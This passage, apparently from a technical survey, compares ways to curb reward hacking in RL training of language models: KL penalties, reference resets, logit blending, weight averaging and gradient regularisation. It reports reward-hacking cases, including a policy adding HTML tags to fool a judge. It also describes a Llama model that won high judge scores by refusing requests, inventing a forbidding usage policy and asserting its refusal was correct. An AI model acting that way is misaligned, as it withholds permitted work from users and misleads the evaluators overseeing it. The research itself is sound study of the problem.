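The penalty depends only on the KL divergence from the current round's reference. In the third round this is 0.52 nats, half as much as in the second, even though the policy now uses the exploit almost every time. Developers who use reference resets should therefore also track the KL divergence from the original model.

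A stronger penalty in each round can offset the resets. Three rounds at β = 3 would end at the β = 1 solution, with the exploit at 3.5%.

In practice, rounds often stop before reaching the optimum. If each round multiplies the probabilities by only $e^{cr/\beta}$, with $c$ below 1, then $k$ rounds are equivalent to a penalty of strength $\beta/(ck)$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 26 rounds at β = 0.001 would be equivalent to a β of about 0.00004 if every round had reached its optimum. The true equivalent is probably higher, because 400 steps per round are unlikely to be enough to reach the optimum when β is as low as 0.001.

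The same accumulation appears in older reinforcement learning theory. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) describes algorithms that penalise distance from the previous policy. As a result, each new policy depends on the sum of all the value estimates so far. A bound on the final error depends on the average of the errors in those estimates, so errors that differ between rounds can partly cancel.

If every round uses the same frozen reward model, its errors are the same each time and can't cancel. If developers train a new reward model before each round, the final policy is the optimum for the average of the $k$ reward models with a KL penalty of strength β/k. An error made by only one of the models then has $1/k$ of the weight it would have if all of them made it.

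### Moving back towards the starting model

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use the same algebra in the other direction. Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the optimum for strength β. Its log-probabilities differ from those of the starting model by $r/\beta$, apart from a constant. Keeping a fraction λ of this difference gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log\pi_0+\lambda\log\pi^*_\beta=\log\pi_0+\frac{r}{\beta/\lambda}+\text{constant}$$

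After rescaling, this is the optimum for strength β/λ, so going halfway back ($\lambda=\tfrac12$) doubles the effective β. This is why going halfway back from the two-round policy in the example restores the one-round policy.

Values of λ above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained policy. Setting λ = 2 gives the policy that a second complete round would produce. A developer who has finished one round can therefore use λ = $k$ to preview the effect of $k$ rounds without more training.

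DeRa, a method from Liu, Guo and colleagues, applies this while the model is generating text. At each token, it runs both the starting model and the trained model and blends their logits, the raw scores that determine each token's probability. Running both models takes about twice the time and memory of running one.

To test the method, they trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1 and varied λ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to β from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also trained a separate model at each of those β values. Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the blended and retrained models did about equally well against the starting model. Both sets of results suggested that a β of 0.1 was too strong a penalty. The two sets of models diverged as λ rose above 1 on another measure, which was how often a model assigned a higher probability to the summary that people preferred.

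Blending can also expose reward hacking with little compute. In another experiment, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as natural prose without adding new claims. It did this well at λ = 2, but at λ = 5, which corresponds to five complete rounds, it copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. They regard the copying as reward hacking. The incoherence may have come partly from pushing the logits so far beyond the trained model.

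*DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to image generators and reports that it is most stable when λ is between 0 and 1.

### Why averaging weights is only an approximation

The exact result concerns the probabilities of whole responses, but DeRa blends and rescales one token at a time. To match the exact result, each token's blended probability would need an extra factor:

$$\sum_{c}\pi_0(c)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*_\beta(c)^{\lambda}$$

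where $c$ runs over every possible continuation after that token. For λ between 0 and 1, this factor equals 1 if the two models agree about what comes next, and is smaller if they disagree. The exact blend therefore avoids openings that lead to text on which the models differ greatly. DeRa, like a token-level penalty, does not take this into account, so it leaves such openings more common than they should be.

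Averaging weights introduces a further error, because a network's logits are not a linear function of its weights. Let $f(\theta)$ be one logit of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\delta$ be the change in weights during training. For small changes,

$$f(\theta_0+\lambda\delta)\approx(1-\lambda)f(\theta_0)+\lambda f(\theta_0+\delta)-\tfrac12\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The last term is the error from averaging weights instead of logits. It is largest halfway between the models and quadruples when the distance between them doubles. *Rewarded soups* accordingly proves the equivalence only approximately, for models with nearby weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) notes that it is exact only if the linear approximation is exact.

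Liu, Guo and colleagues compared averaging weights with blending logits on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Averaging worked, but the model scored lower on the conversation test MT-Bench than with blending. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a compromise in which a single model is trained to match the blended probabilities, so users don't have to run two models.

### GRPO's usual penalty follows a different rule

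The β/k rule assumes the intended KL penalty. The optimum under GRPO's usual penalty has a different formula, given earlier, with a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that this constant is β plus the policy's average reward, for large groups and if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Since that average changes from round to round, $k$ rounds at β are no longer equivalent to one round at β/k. In the three-response example, one round at β = 0.5 gives the exploit a probability of 86%, while two rounds at β = 1 give it 94%. In this case, reference resets weaken the penalty even more than the β/k rule predicts.

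Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which can make the reference model almost irrelevant. Vojnovic and Yun consider a prompt with only two possible answers. For large groups, the higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, no matter how small its nonzero probability was under the reference model. At β = 0.04, which they give as the default in the widely used TRL library, this lower bound is 99.8%. If the higher-scoring answer is an exploit, a fixed reference would do almost nothing to stop it once training reached the optimum.

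### Experiments in which resets did better

Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets on summaries of Reddit posts. Each policy's starting model wrote pairs of summaries, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better summary in each of about 278,000 pairs. The researchers trained a proxy reward model on those choices, then trained the policy against the proxy. They used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and normally reset the reference every 200 steps.

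The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary from the dataset.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with a moving reference (TR-DPO) | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
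| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made no real difference for the fourth. The table has no error bars, but an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), gives a rough idea of the noise. Pythia 1B, trained there with PPO on the same task, had a win rate with a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three seeds. The three large gains are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

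Moving the reference did not consistently improve DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

An experiment with Pythia 1B tested whether a weaker penalty would work as well as resets. It compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06, which should be equivalent after five complete rounds. At step 1,200, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Six rounds had ended by then, so the matching β was 0.05. This small mismatch is unlikely to explain the gap, since an even weaker penalty would normally allow more hacking.

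None of the fixed β values they tried matched the resets. They also tested a schedule that kept the original reference but lowered the penalty to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third, and so on. The schedule did better than a constant β but still fell short of the resets.

NVIDIA's hard resets combine a new reference with a fresh optimiser. In their 2025 study, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tested the two changes separately on Pythia 1B, with one seed each. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting only the optimiser and the critic gave 60.0%, while moving only the reference gave 67.5%. In this setting, the new reference accounted for nearly all of the gain, which helps to rule out the fresh optimiser as the explanation.

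### Why can the results differ if the optimum is the same?

Lowering β to β/k and resetting the reference should have the same effect during training, not just at the end, if every earlier round reached its optimum. Let $\pi^*_k$ be the optimum that both methods share in round $k$. Their objectives are then

$$J_{\text{resets}}=\text{constant}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_k),\qquad J_{\text{schedule}}=\text{constant}-\frac{\beta}{k}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_k)$$

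The gradient with resets is $k$ times as large but points in the same direction. The Adam optimiser rescales gradients, so it should remove most of this difference in size. So the gap in gold reward must come mainly from a departure from the theory's assumptions.

One such departure is the form of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues used TRL's standard penalty in the loss, and the β/k rule does not apply exactly to that form. The difference in form probably isn't the whole explanation, because a moving reference also helped in the PPO experiment, where the penalty was part of the reward.

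Unfinished rounds are a more likely cause. A reset makes the current policy the new reference, so any departure from the theoretical optimum carries over into the next round. Under the schedule, the optimum still depends only on the original model, the proxy reward and β.

Suppose that in the first round of the three-response example, the policy learns to prefer the better answer but samples the exploit too rarely to learn it, so the exploit stays at 0.1%. After a reference reset, the optimal policy for the second round at β = 1 uses the exploit 2.8% of the time and has a true reward of 1.71. With the schedule, the optimal policy for the second round still uses it 51% of the time and has a true reward of 0.87. Resets help in this example because the policy has to learn the exploit from scratch in each round. But resets would only delay the hacking, because further rounds would make the exploit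 more common.

One result counts against this as the main explanation. Ackermann and colleagues found that longer rounds generally gave more gold reward at a given KL divergence, even though a longer round gives the policy more time to learn an exploit.

### The flatness explanation

Ackermann and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to what happens after the reward stops rising. They call a region of weight space flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the expected proxy reward, and sharp if small changes can reduce it a lot. In their account, each round goes through the following stages:

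1. The reset removes the penalty, the policy gradient becomes large and the proxy reward rises quickly.
2. The proxy reward levels off, but training continues.
3. The gradient shrinks as the policy settles into a flatter region. Ordinary gradient descent tends to favour such regions, an effect called implicit gradient regularisation.
4. The reward model is more accurate for the responses that the policy now produces.
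5. The next reset makes this policy the reference, so the penalty keeps the next round close to the region where the reward model is accurate.

They measured these changes in a run with Pythia 1B. To estimate sharpness, they perturbed the weights in 32 random ways and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward. To measure the proxy reward model's prediction error, they tested it on new pairs of policy responses labelled by the gold model. Within each round, the size of the gradient, the sharpness and the prediction error all fell after the reward levelled off.

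This account affects when to reset. *Scaling Up RL* describes resetting when validation scores stagnate or fall, whereas Ackermann and colleagues recommend training well past the point where the reward stops rising before resetting. But very long rounds are expensive, so they settled on 200 steps instead of 400.

The measurements don't prove that flatness caused the improvement. If a policy's responses become nearly identical, the gradient also shrinks, because no response scores much better than the group's average. Tracking the variety of the responses would help separate the two effects. Ackermann and colleagues also penalised the size of the gradient directly, which is a stronger test of their explanation.

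### Does a flat region mean an accurate reward?

The theoretical argument compares pairs of similar responses. Suppose the true reward changes gradually, so that two responses at a distance of at most $\delta$ differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the proxy scores differ by more than a larger amount $K$, the proxy must be wrong about how much better one response is. Ackermann and colleagues prove that

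$$\text{excess prediction error}\;\ge\;2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

where $P$ is the share of the policy's response pairs with this problem and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. The excess error is the proxy's average loss when it predicts preferences, minus the loss of the true reward.

For example, suppose that $K=3$, $L\delta=0.5$, and 10% of pairs are affected. The excess error is then at least 0.02, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for a reward model that guesses at random. The researchers also show that a flatter optimum allows fewer affected pairs, which lowers this minimum.

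This proves that a reward model is inaccurate if it scores similar responses very differently, but not that it is accurate otherwise, since its errors can also change gradually between similar responses. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could settle in a flat region where the reward model is wrong. Favouring flat regions could then even cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this and know of no proxy reward with this property.

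A reward model that always gives similar scores to similar responses can still be exploited. For example, if it adds a little to the score for every extra sentence, the policy gains by padding its answers.

The proof also assumes that each response is a point in a continuous space and that the policy samples these points from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Language models choose discrete tokens, and the spread of their responses changes during training. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. Counting changed words would not work, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a summary. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the model's internal representations, which may reflect similarity of meaning.

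The assumption that true reward changes gradually is easiest to defend for qualities such as style. The researchers acknowledge that it is much harder to defend for maths, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

Image generation fits the theory better because small changes to an image are easy to define. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against a reward model and measured sharpness, which is how far the reward fell when they altered the images slightly in the direction that lowered it most. As sharpness rose, scores from two other reward models, used as substitutes for human judgement, tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. These correlations come from tracking a model during training, so sharpness and the scores could both have changed for some other reason.

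## Which method gives the most true reward, and at what cost?

Few experiments compare these methods directly, and none appears to test KL penalties, both kinds of reset and weight averaging in one setting. In the most complete comparison, a KL penalty and reference resets gave about the same true reward on average, and a newer method called gradient regularisation usually beat both. The inventors of gradient regularisation ran that comparison, and some of their other results are less favourable to the method.

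Researchers also disagree about whether a KL penalty helps at all. It clearly helped in that comparison, but a team that wasn't proposing a competing method tried penalties of several strengths and saw similar reward hacking with all of them.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each method needs its own tuning, because a badly chosen penalty can do worse than no penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also found that gradient regularisation worked best at a higher learning rate than the other methods did, so a shared rate would have favoured either gradient regularisation or the others.

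The final score has to come from something other than the training reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), for example, trained a counselling model against a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences, then tested the counselling model on a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations. The paper treated a falling benchmark score with a rising reward as the sign of hacking.

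Even a strong separate judge can have the same weakness as the training reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judge models to imitate the ratings of a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a small judge that reasons before scoring. The Llama model also earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note that the refusal was correct. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular creative-writing test, where the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

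A fair comparison would also use several random seeds and show true reward at every level of drift. Most of the experiments below report only endpoints, and many use only one run per method.

### How gradient regularisation works

Gradient regularisation steers training directly towards flat regions of weight space, which Ackermann and colleagues credit for the success of reference resets. It needs no reference model. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected proxy reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, training maximises

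$$J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

The second term penalises the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes at the current weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. (The researchers write the objective without the ½, but this version matches their code.)

Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. The algorithm instead compares the gradient at two nearby points:

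1. Sample responses, score them and compute the gradient $g$.
2. Move the weights a tiny distance in the direction that lowers the reward, to $\theta'=\theta-\varepsilon g$, with ε = 0.001.
3. Compute the gradient $g'$ at $\theta'$, using the same responses and scores.
4. Return to $\theta$ and update the weights in the direction $g-\gamma\,(g-g')/\varepsilon$.

The correction weakens the update where the slope gets steeper as the policy climbs, as it does at the foot of a sharp peak, and strengthens it where the slope is levelling off. In the maths experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, so apart from some clipping of large gradients, the formula reduced to $g'$, and the policy followed the gradient at a slightly worse point nearby. This is close to sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique for supervised learning.

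In summarisation runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, Ackermann and colleagues found that strong gradient regularisation reduced the reward model's prediction error to below its initial value. They did not see this with a KL penalty or with reference resets. This result supports the idea that gradient regularisation keeps the reward model accurate.

Gradient regularisation is a remedy for reward hacking. Its objective has no term for distance from the starting model, so it does not directly limit drift or protect earlier abilities.

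### The AlpacaFarm comparison

Ackermann and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions for simulating RLHF, to fine-tune and train Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. For each size, GPT-4.1 Nano chose between pairs of the fine-tuned model's responses, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. They then trained the policy against that reward model, stopping each run early based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the results by comparing the policy's responses with reference responses.

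| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets with a KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat early stopping alone by 4 to 9 points. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty only stops the policy earlier on the same curve. One possible reason is that a policy without the penalty moves so fast that it passes its best point between two evaluations.

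Another experiment favours early stopping. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes an automatic detector of reward hacking and uses it to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model won more comparisons than one trained with a KL penalty.

Reference resets and the plain KL penalty were close at the two smaller sizes, but the penalty was 3.6 points ahead at 3B. For the 1.5B model, the researchers repeated the whole procedure, including the fine-tuning and the reward model, with three seeds. The table above gives the results for seed 2.

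| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| Reference resets with a KL penalty | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |

The seed mattered more than the method. Resets did best with seed 3, which had the most accurate reward model, and worst with seed 1. This is expected if resets mainly let the policy move further, since moving further helps only when the reward is reliable.

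Resets may have gained so much more in the summarisation experiments partly because the reward models there learned from about 278,000 comparisons, while those for AlpacaFarm learned from 43,000 to 86,000. The summarisation runs also lasted longer. With the usual reset every 200 steps, the 500-step AlpacaFarm runs at 0.5B and 3B would have had only two each.

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three 1.5B runs, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Its largest lead, 6.4 points at 3B, comes from a single run. The researchers tried only two values of β at that size, so a better-tuned penalty might narrow the gap, but they list only one value of γ for gradient regularisation. The scores measure agreement with GPT-4.1 Nano, which also supplied the training labels, so a model can score higher by matching GPT-4.1 Nano's biases.

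The ranking is different on the summarisation task. Ackermann and colleagues used Pythia 1B and the gold reward model to test details of gradient regularisation, such as whether to sample new responses in step 3. The best of these runs scored 58.4%. In the main summarisation experiment, the same model reached 62.2% with a KL penalty and 78.1% with reference resets. The comparison is not fair, because the gradient regularisation tests used one seed each and may have been shorter, but it is a reason to doubt that gradient regularisation is better in general.

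### When the judge has a weakness

The GSM8K experiment, in which an unrestrained policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%, also tested a KL penalty and gradient regularisation. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave up to 2 points of reward for correctness, and rule-based checks gave up to 3 more for format. For comparison, Ackermann and colleagues also trained policies with a rule in place of the judge. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

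| Method | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The judge's instructions use tags to separate the problem, the response and the correct solution, so the HTML tags the policy learned to add may have caused the judge to misidentify these parts. The policy's gradient norm rose as the hacking began, which could serve as a warning sign in other runs.

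The KL penalty prevented the collapse of the 1.5B policy but helped the 0.5B policy only a little. With the rule-based reward, the same penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's score by 8 points and barely lowered the 1.5B policy's. The smaller model solved only 3% of the problems at the start, so it probably had to move much further from the reference model to learn the task.

These results may understate what a KL penalty can do. The researchers took β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it for maths, although they didn't tune γ either. They didn't test reference resets on GSM8K. The 0.5B results are averages over three seeds, but the 1.5B results appear to come from single runs.

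A better judge is an alternative to regularisation. A 0.5B policy trained with gradient regularisation and the 1.5B judge was as accurate as an unregularised policy trained with a 4B judge. Training took 84 minutes with the smaller judge and 88 with the larger one.

Gradient regularisation also helped where the reward was hard to exploit. On MATH, a set of harder problems, a 1.5B policy reached 57.6% with it and 54.8% without. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unregularised policy improved from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, which is a loose use of the term because the policy made its gains by answering easy questions correctly.

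### Other direct tests

Liu and colleagues, who were not proposing a regularisation method, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gives scores without reasoning first. They used KL penalty weights (β) of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by gpt-oss-120b, which supplied the judge's training labels, showed that the policies hacked their reward in similar ways at every β.

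The way GRPO scales rewards may explain the difference from AlpacaFarm, where β = 0.1 worked best for the 1.5B policy. Liu and colleagues used standard GRPO. Under Vojnovic and Yun's bound, a policy trained this way with β = 0.1 gives the higher-scoring of two answers a probability of at least 99%. Ackermann and colleagues used the version that does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the same β restrained their policy more. A much stronger penalty might have worked for Liu and colleagues too.

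Which tokens the penalty covers may also matter. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a KL penalty on changes in the model's predictions of the prompt tokens, but not the response tokens. In three tasks with known hacks, hack rates stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. The paper suggests that a model learns to hack partly by changing how it represents the task, and reports that steering the model's internal activations worked better on the prompt than on the response.

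### What happens to other abilities

A method that gives more true reward on one task may also do more damage to the model's other abilities. *CFA* trained Qwen3-VL vision-language models on one new task at a time and measured the worst loss on any of ten other benchmarks. Plain GRPO cut the model's score on a test of counting objects in images by up to 67%. Average scores barely changed, because other benchmarks improved in the same runs.

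The worst loss with a KL penalty was still 36%. When the researchers trained Google's Gemma 4 E2B, the run with a KL penalty lost 52.7% on its worst benchmark, while the run without one lost 13.4%. These were single runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. But the penalty applies only to prompts from the new task, so it doesn't directly limit changes in how the model responds to other prompts.

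The researchers instead propose penalising changes in the model's predictions on random strings of tokens. This kept the worst loss to 9.1% or less in the main experiments. Random strings resemble no particular task, which they argue helps protect abilities nobody thought to test.

Evidence on weight averaging is mixed. Lin and colleagues found that it gave the best compromise between reward and retained abilities, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging just two models did not reduce forgetting. Reinforcement learning may need less protection against forgetting than supervised training. *Retaining by Doing* attributes reinforcement learning's lower rate of forgetting to the model learning from its own responses, not to the KL penalty.

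### What the methods cost to run

The last column of the table shows the average time the three 1.5B runs on AlpacaFarm took to reach their early-stopped checkpoints with eight GH200 GPUs.

| Method | Extra models stored | Extra work per step | Added training steps | Settings to tune | Time on AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Reference model | Forward pass through the reference | None | β | 30 minutes |
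| Reference resets | Reference model | Forward pass through the reference | Each round continues after the reward levels off | β, reset interval | 28 minutes |
| Moving average as reference | The average, in place of a fixed reference | Forward pass through the average, and occasional averaging | None | β, decay rate, update interval | Not tested |
| Policy resets (Elastic Reset) | Starting model and average, which can stay off the GPU | Averaging | Enough to regain the reward lost at each reset | Reset interval, decay rate | Not tested |
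| Averaging with the starting model after training | Starting model, on disk | None | None | Averaging ratio | Not tested |
| WARP | A moving average for each policy, and the round's starting model | Forward pass through the average, and averaging | About five times as many in total | β, decay rate, averaging ratios, numbers of policies and rounds | Not tested |
| Gradient regularisation | None, apart from a temporary copy of the weights | Second forward and backward pass | None | γ, ε | 16 minutes |

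Gradient regularisation was quickest partly because it used a higher learning rate, and its time ranged from 8.5 to 22 minutes across seeds. The times exclude tuning. For each of the two smaller policies, Ackermann and colleagues tried five values of β for the plain penalty and three for the version with resets. An averaging ratio can be tuned without further training.

In *CFA*, a KL penalty made each step 37% slower. The random-token method added only about 11%, because it runs the reference model just once, before training. Ackermann and colleagues report that gradient regularisation raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. Those update times look too short for a full batch of 1,024 responses, so the true overhead is probably more than the 1% these figures imply.

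## Do models trained on checkable answers and long tasks still need these methods?

Developers often train on verifiable rewards without a KL penalty, and the models still learn well, though some runs collapse. They now usually address collapse by limiting how far the policy moves from the copy that generated its training samples, rather than from the starting model. This makes training more stable but gives little protection against reward hacking, which remains possible whenever a wrong answer can pass the check.

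### Why developers dropped the penalty

A program that compares a final answer with the known solution gives the same result however unusual the reasoning is, whereas a reward model's score can change. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, and says this is why the KL penalty now plays a smaller role.

The other argument is that a penalty holds back learning. DAPO, an open training recipe from 2025, was an early example of this argument. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) summarises the case for dropping the penalty as the claim that it is too conservative for models that reason at length.

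In theory, a small penalty should hardly hold back accuracy at all. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and let $p_0$ be the starting model's success rate on a problem. Dymetman shows that the best policy under the penalty has a success rate $\mu$ given by

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, the last factor is about 22,000, so a problem the starting model solves 1% of the time would then have a success rate of 99.6%. Solving it every time requires a KL divergence of at least $-\ln p_0$, or 4.6 nats. The penalty for that is less than half a point of reward, and the gain is almost a full point. By this calculation, β = 0.1 would be a serious obstacle only on problems the starting model solves less than about once in 22,000 attempts.

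Real runs exceed this minimum because changes in style and length also add to the divergence. Noise in the KL estimate can cause further problems, as may have happened in NVIDIA's long training run. Dropping the penalty avoids these problems and saves memory.

Drift does not always grow uncontrollably without a KL penalty. Lambert shows training curves from a GRPO run with no penalty (β = 0) that started from the base model OLMo-2-7B. Over about a million episodes, the reward increased while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. He describes this pattern as healthy.

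### What recent recipes do

According to Lambert, the KL penalty is disappearing from training recipes for agents that use tools over many steps. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to make the model improve faster. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

Other accounts cite Kimi as an example of keeping the penalty. The disagreement may be about which model the distance is measured from. Lambert also describes a rule in Kimi K3 that ignores tokens on which the policy has moved too far from the policy that sampled them. That rule limits distance from the sampling policy, not from the starting model.

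In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with programs checking the outcome. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but gave a lower overall reward than no penalty, so their final recipe omits it (β = 0). They report this in a single sentence, without the β tested or any scores, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. Lambert co-wrote the paper, so his lecture is not independent support for it.

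The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 41.9% to 57.2% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks. It also improved on tasks outside its training data, from 44.0% to 53.5% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME maths problems. These results show no sign of lost abilities, but they cover only coding and maths, and Ivison and colleagues don't report tests of less related skills such as writing or conversation.

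Early stopping gave some of the protection that a KL penalty might have given. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and the researchers evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one.

### Does training stay close to the starting model anyway?

Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model, even without a KL penalty.

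They trained dozens of models with GRPO and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, varied the settings, and compared how well models with the same accuracy on the new task kept their earlier abilities. The supervised models forgot more. On maths, even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain why it causes less forgetting. It learns from the policy's own responses, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. To separate these effects, the researchers also tested a method that only reinforces the policy's own correct answers, and SimPO, which learns from both good and bad answers in a fixed dataset. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like supervised fine-tuning, so learning from the policy's own responses seems to be what limits forgetting.

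The $R^2$ of 0.96 between KL divergence and forgetting comes from a toy test in which a small network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For a picture of an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so very different policies could be equally accurate.

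In this test, the divergence used in the usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ did slightly better. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse, with $R^2$ values of 0.34 to 0.58.

The toy test is also evidence that staying close to the starting network itself protects old abilities. The researchers worked out which perfectly accurate labels would move the network least, then trained it on them with ordinary supervised learning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

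### Limits of the theory

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, which is not generally true for neural networks. It also treats training as repeating two exact steps, keeping only the correct responses and then fitting the policy to them.

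Ordinary gradient steps can behave differently. Suppose each response $y$ has its own adjustable logit. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that logit is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If two correct answers have probabilities of 20% and 10%, the average reward is 0.3, and their logits rise at rates of 0.14 and 0.07. The more common answer pulls further ahead. The closest successful policy would instead keep the two answers at their original ratio of two to one.

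The experiments tested only one small language model and did not cover algorithms that learn from slightly outdated samples, which are common in training on long tasks. The losses under plain GRPO in *CFA* also show that learning from the policy's own responses does not always protect old abilities.

On-policy training therefore reduces but does not remove the need for a penalty against forgetting. It offers no comparable protection against reward hacking. An exploit that passes the check counts as a success, so the fully successful policy closest to the starting model may use it often.

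### What remains of the base model's variety?

When every correct answer earns 1, the reward alone does not favour variety. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a thousand different ones. Dymetman compares both with what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to its correct answers:

$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{p_0}\ \text{ if } y \text{ is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

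The filtered model keeps the base model's preferences among correct answers, and of all fully correct policies, it has the lowest KL divergence from the base model. In theory, a KL penalty with any positive β, however small, favours variety among policies that earn equal reward, and the optimum approaches the filtered model as β shrinks towards zero. When β is exactly zero, nothing in the objective favours variety.

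A tiny penalty may still fail in practice, because a network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first symbol equals the last. His policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it. It has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last, so the easiest way for it to produce a correct sequence is to repeat one symbol.

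| β | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, and a wide spread of other sequences |
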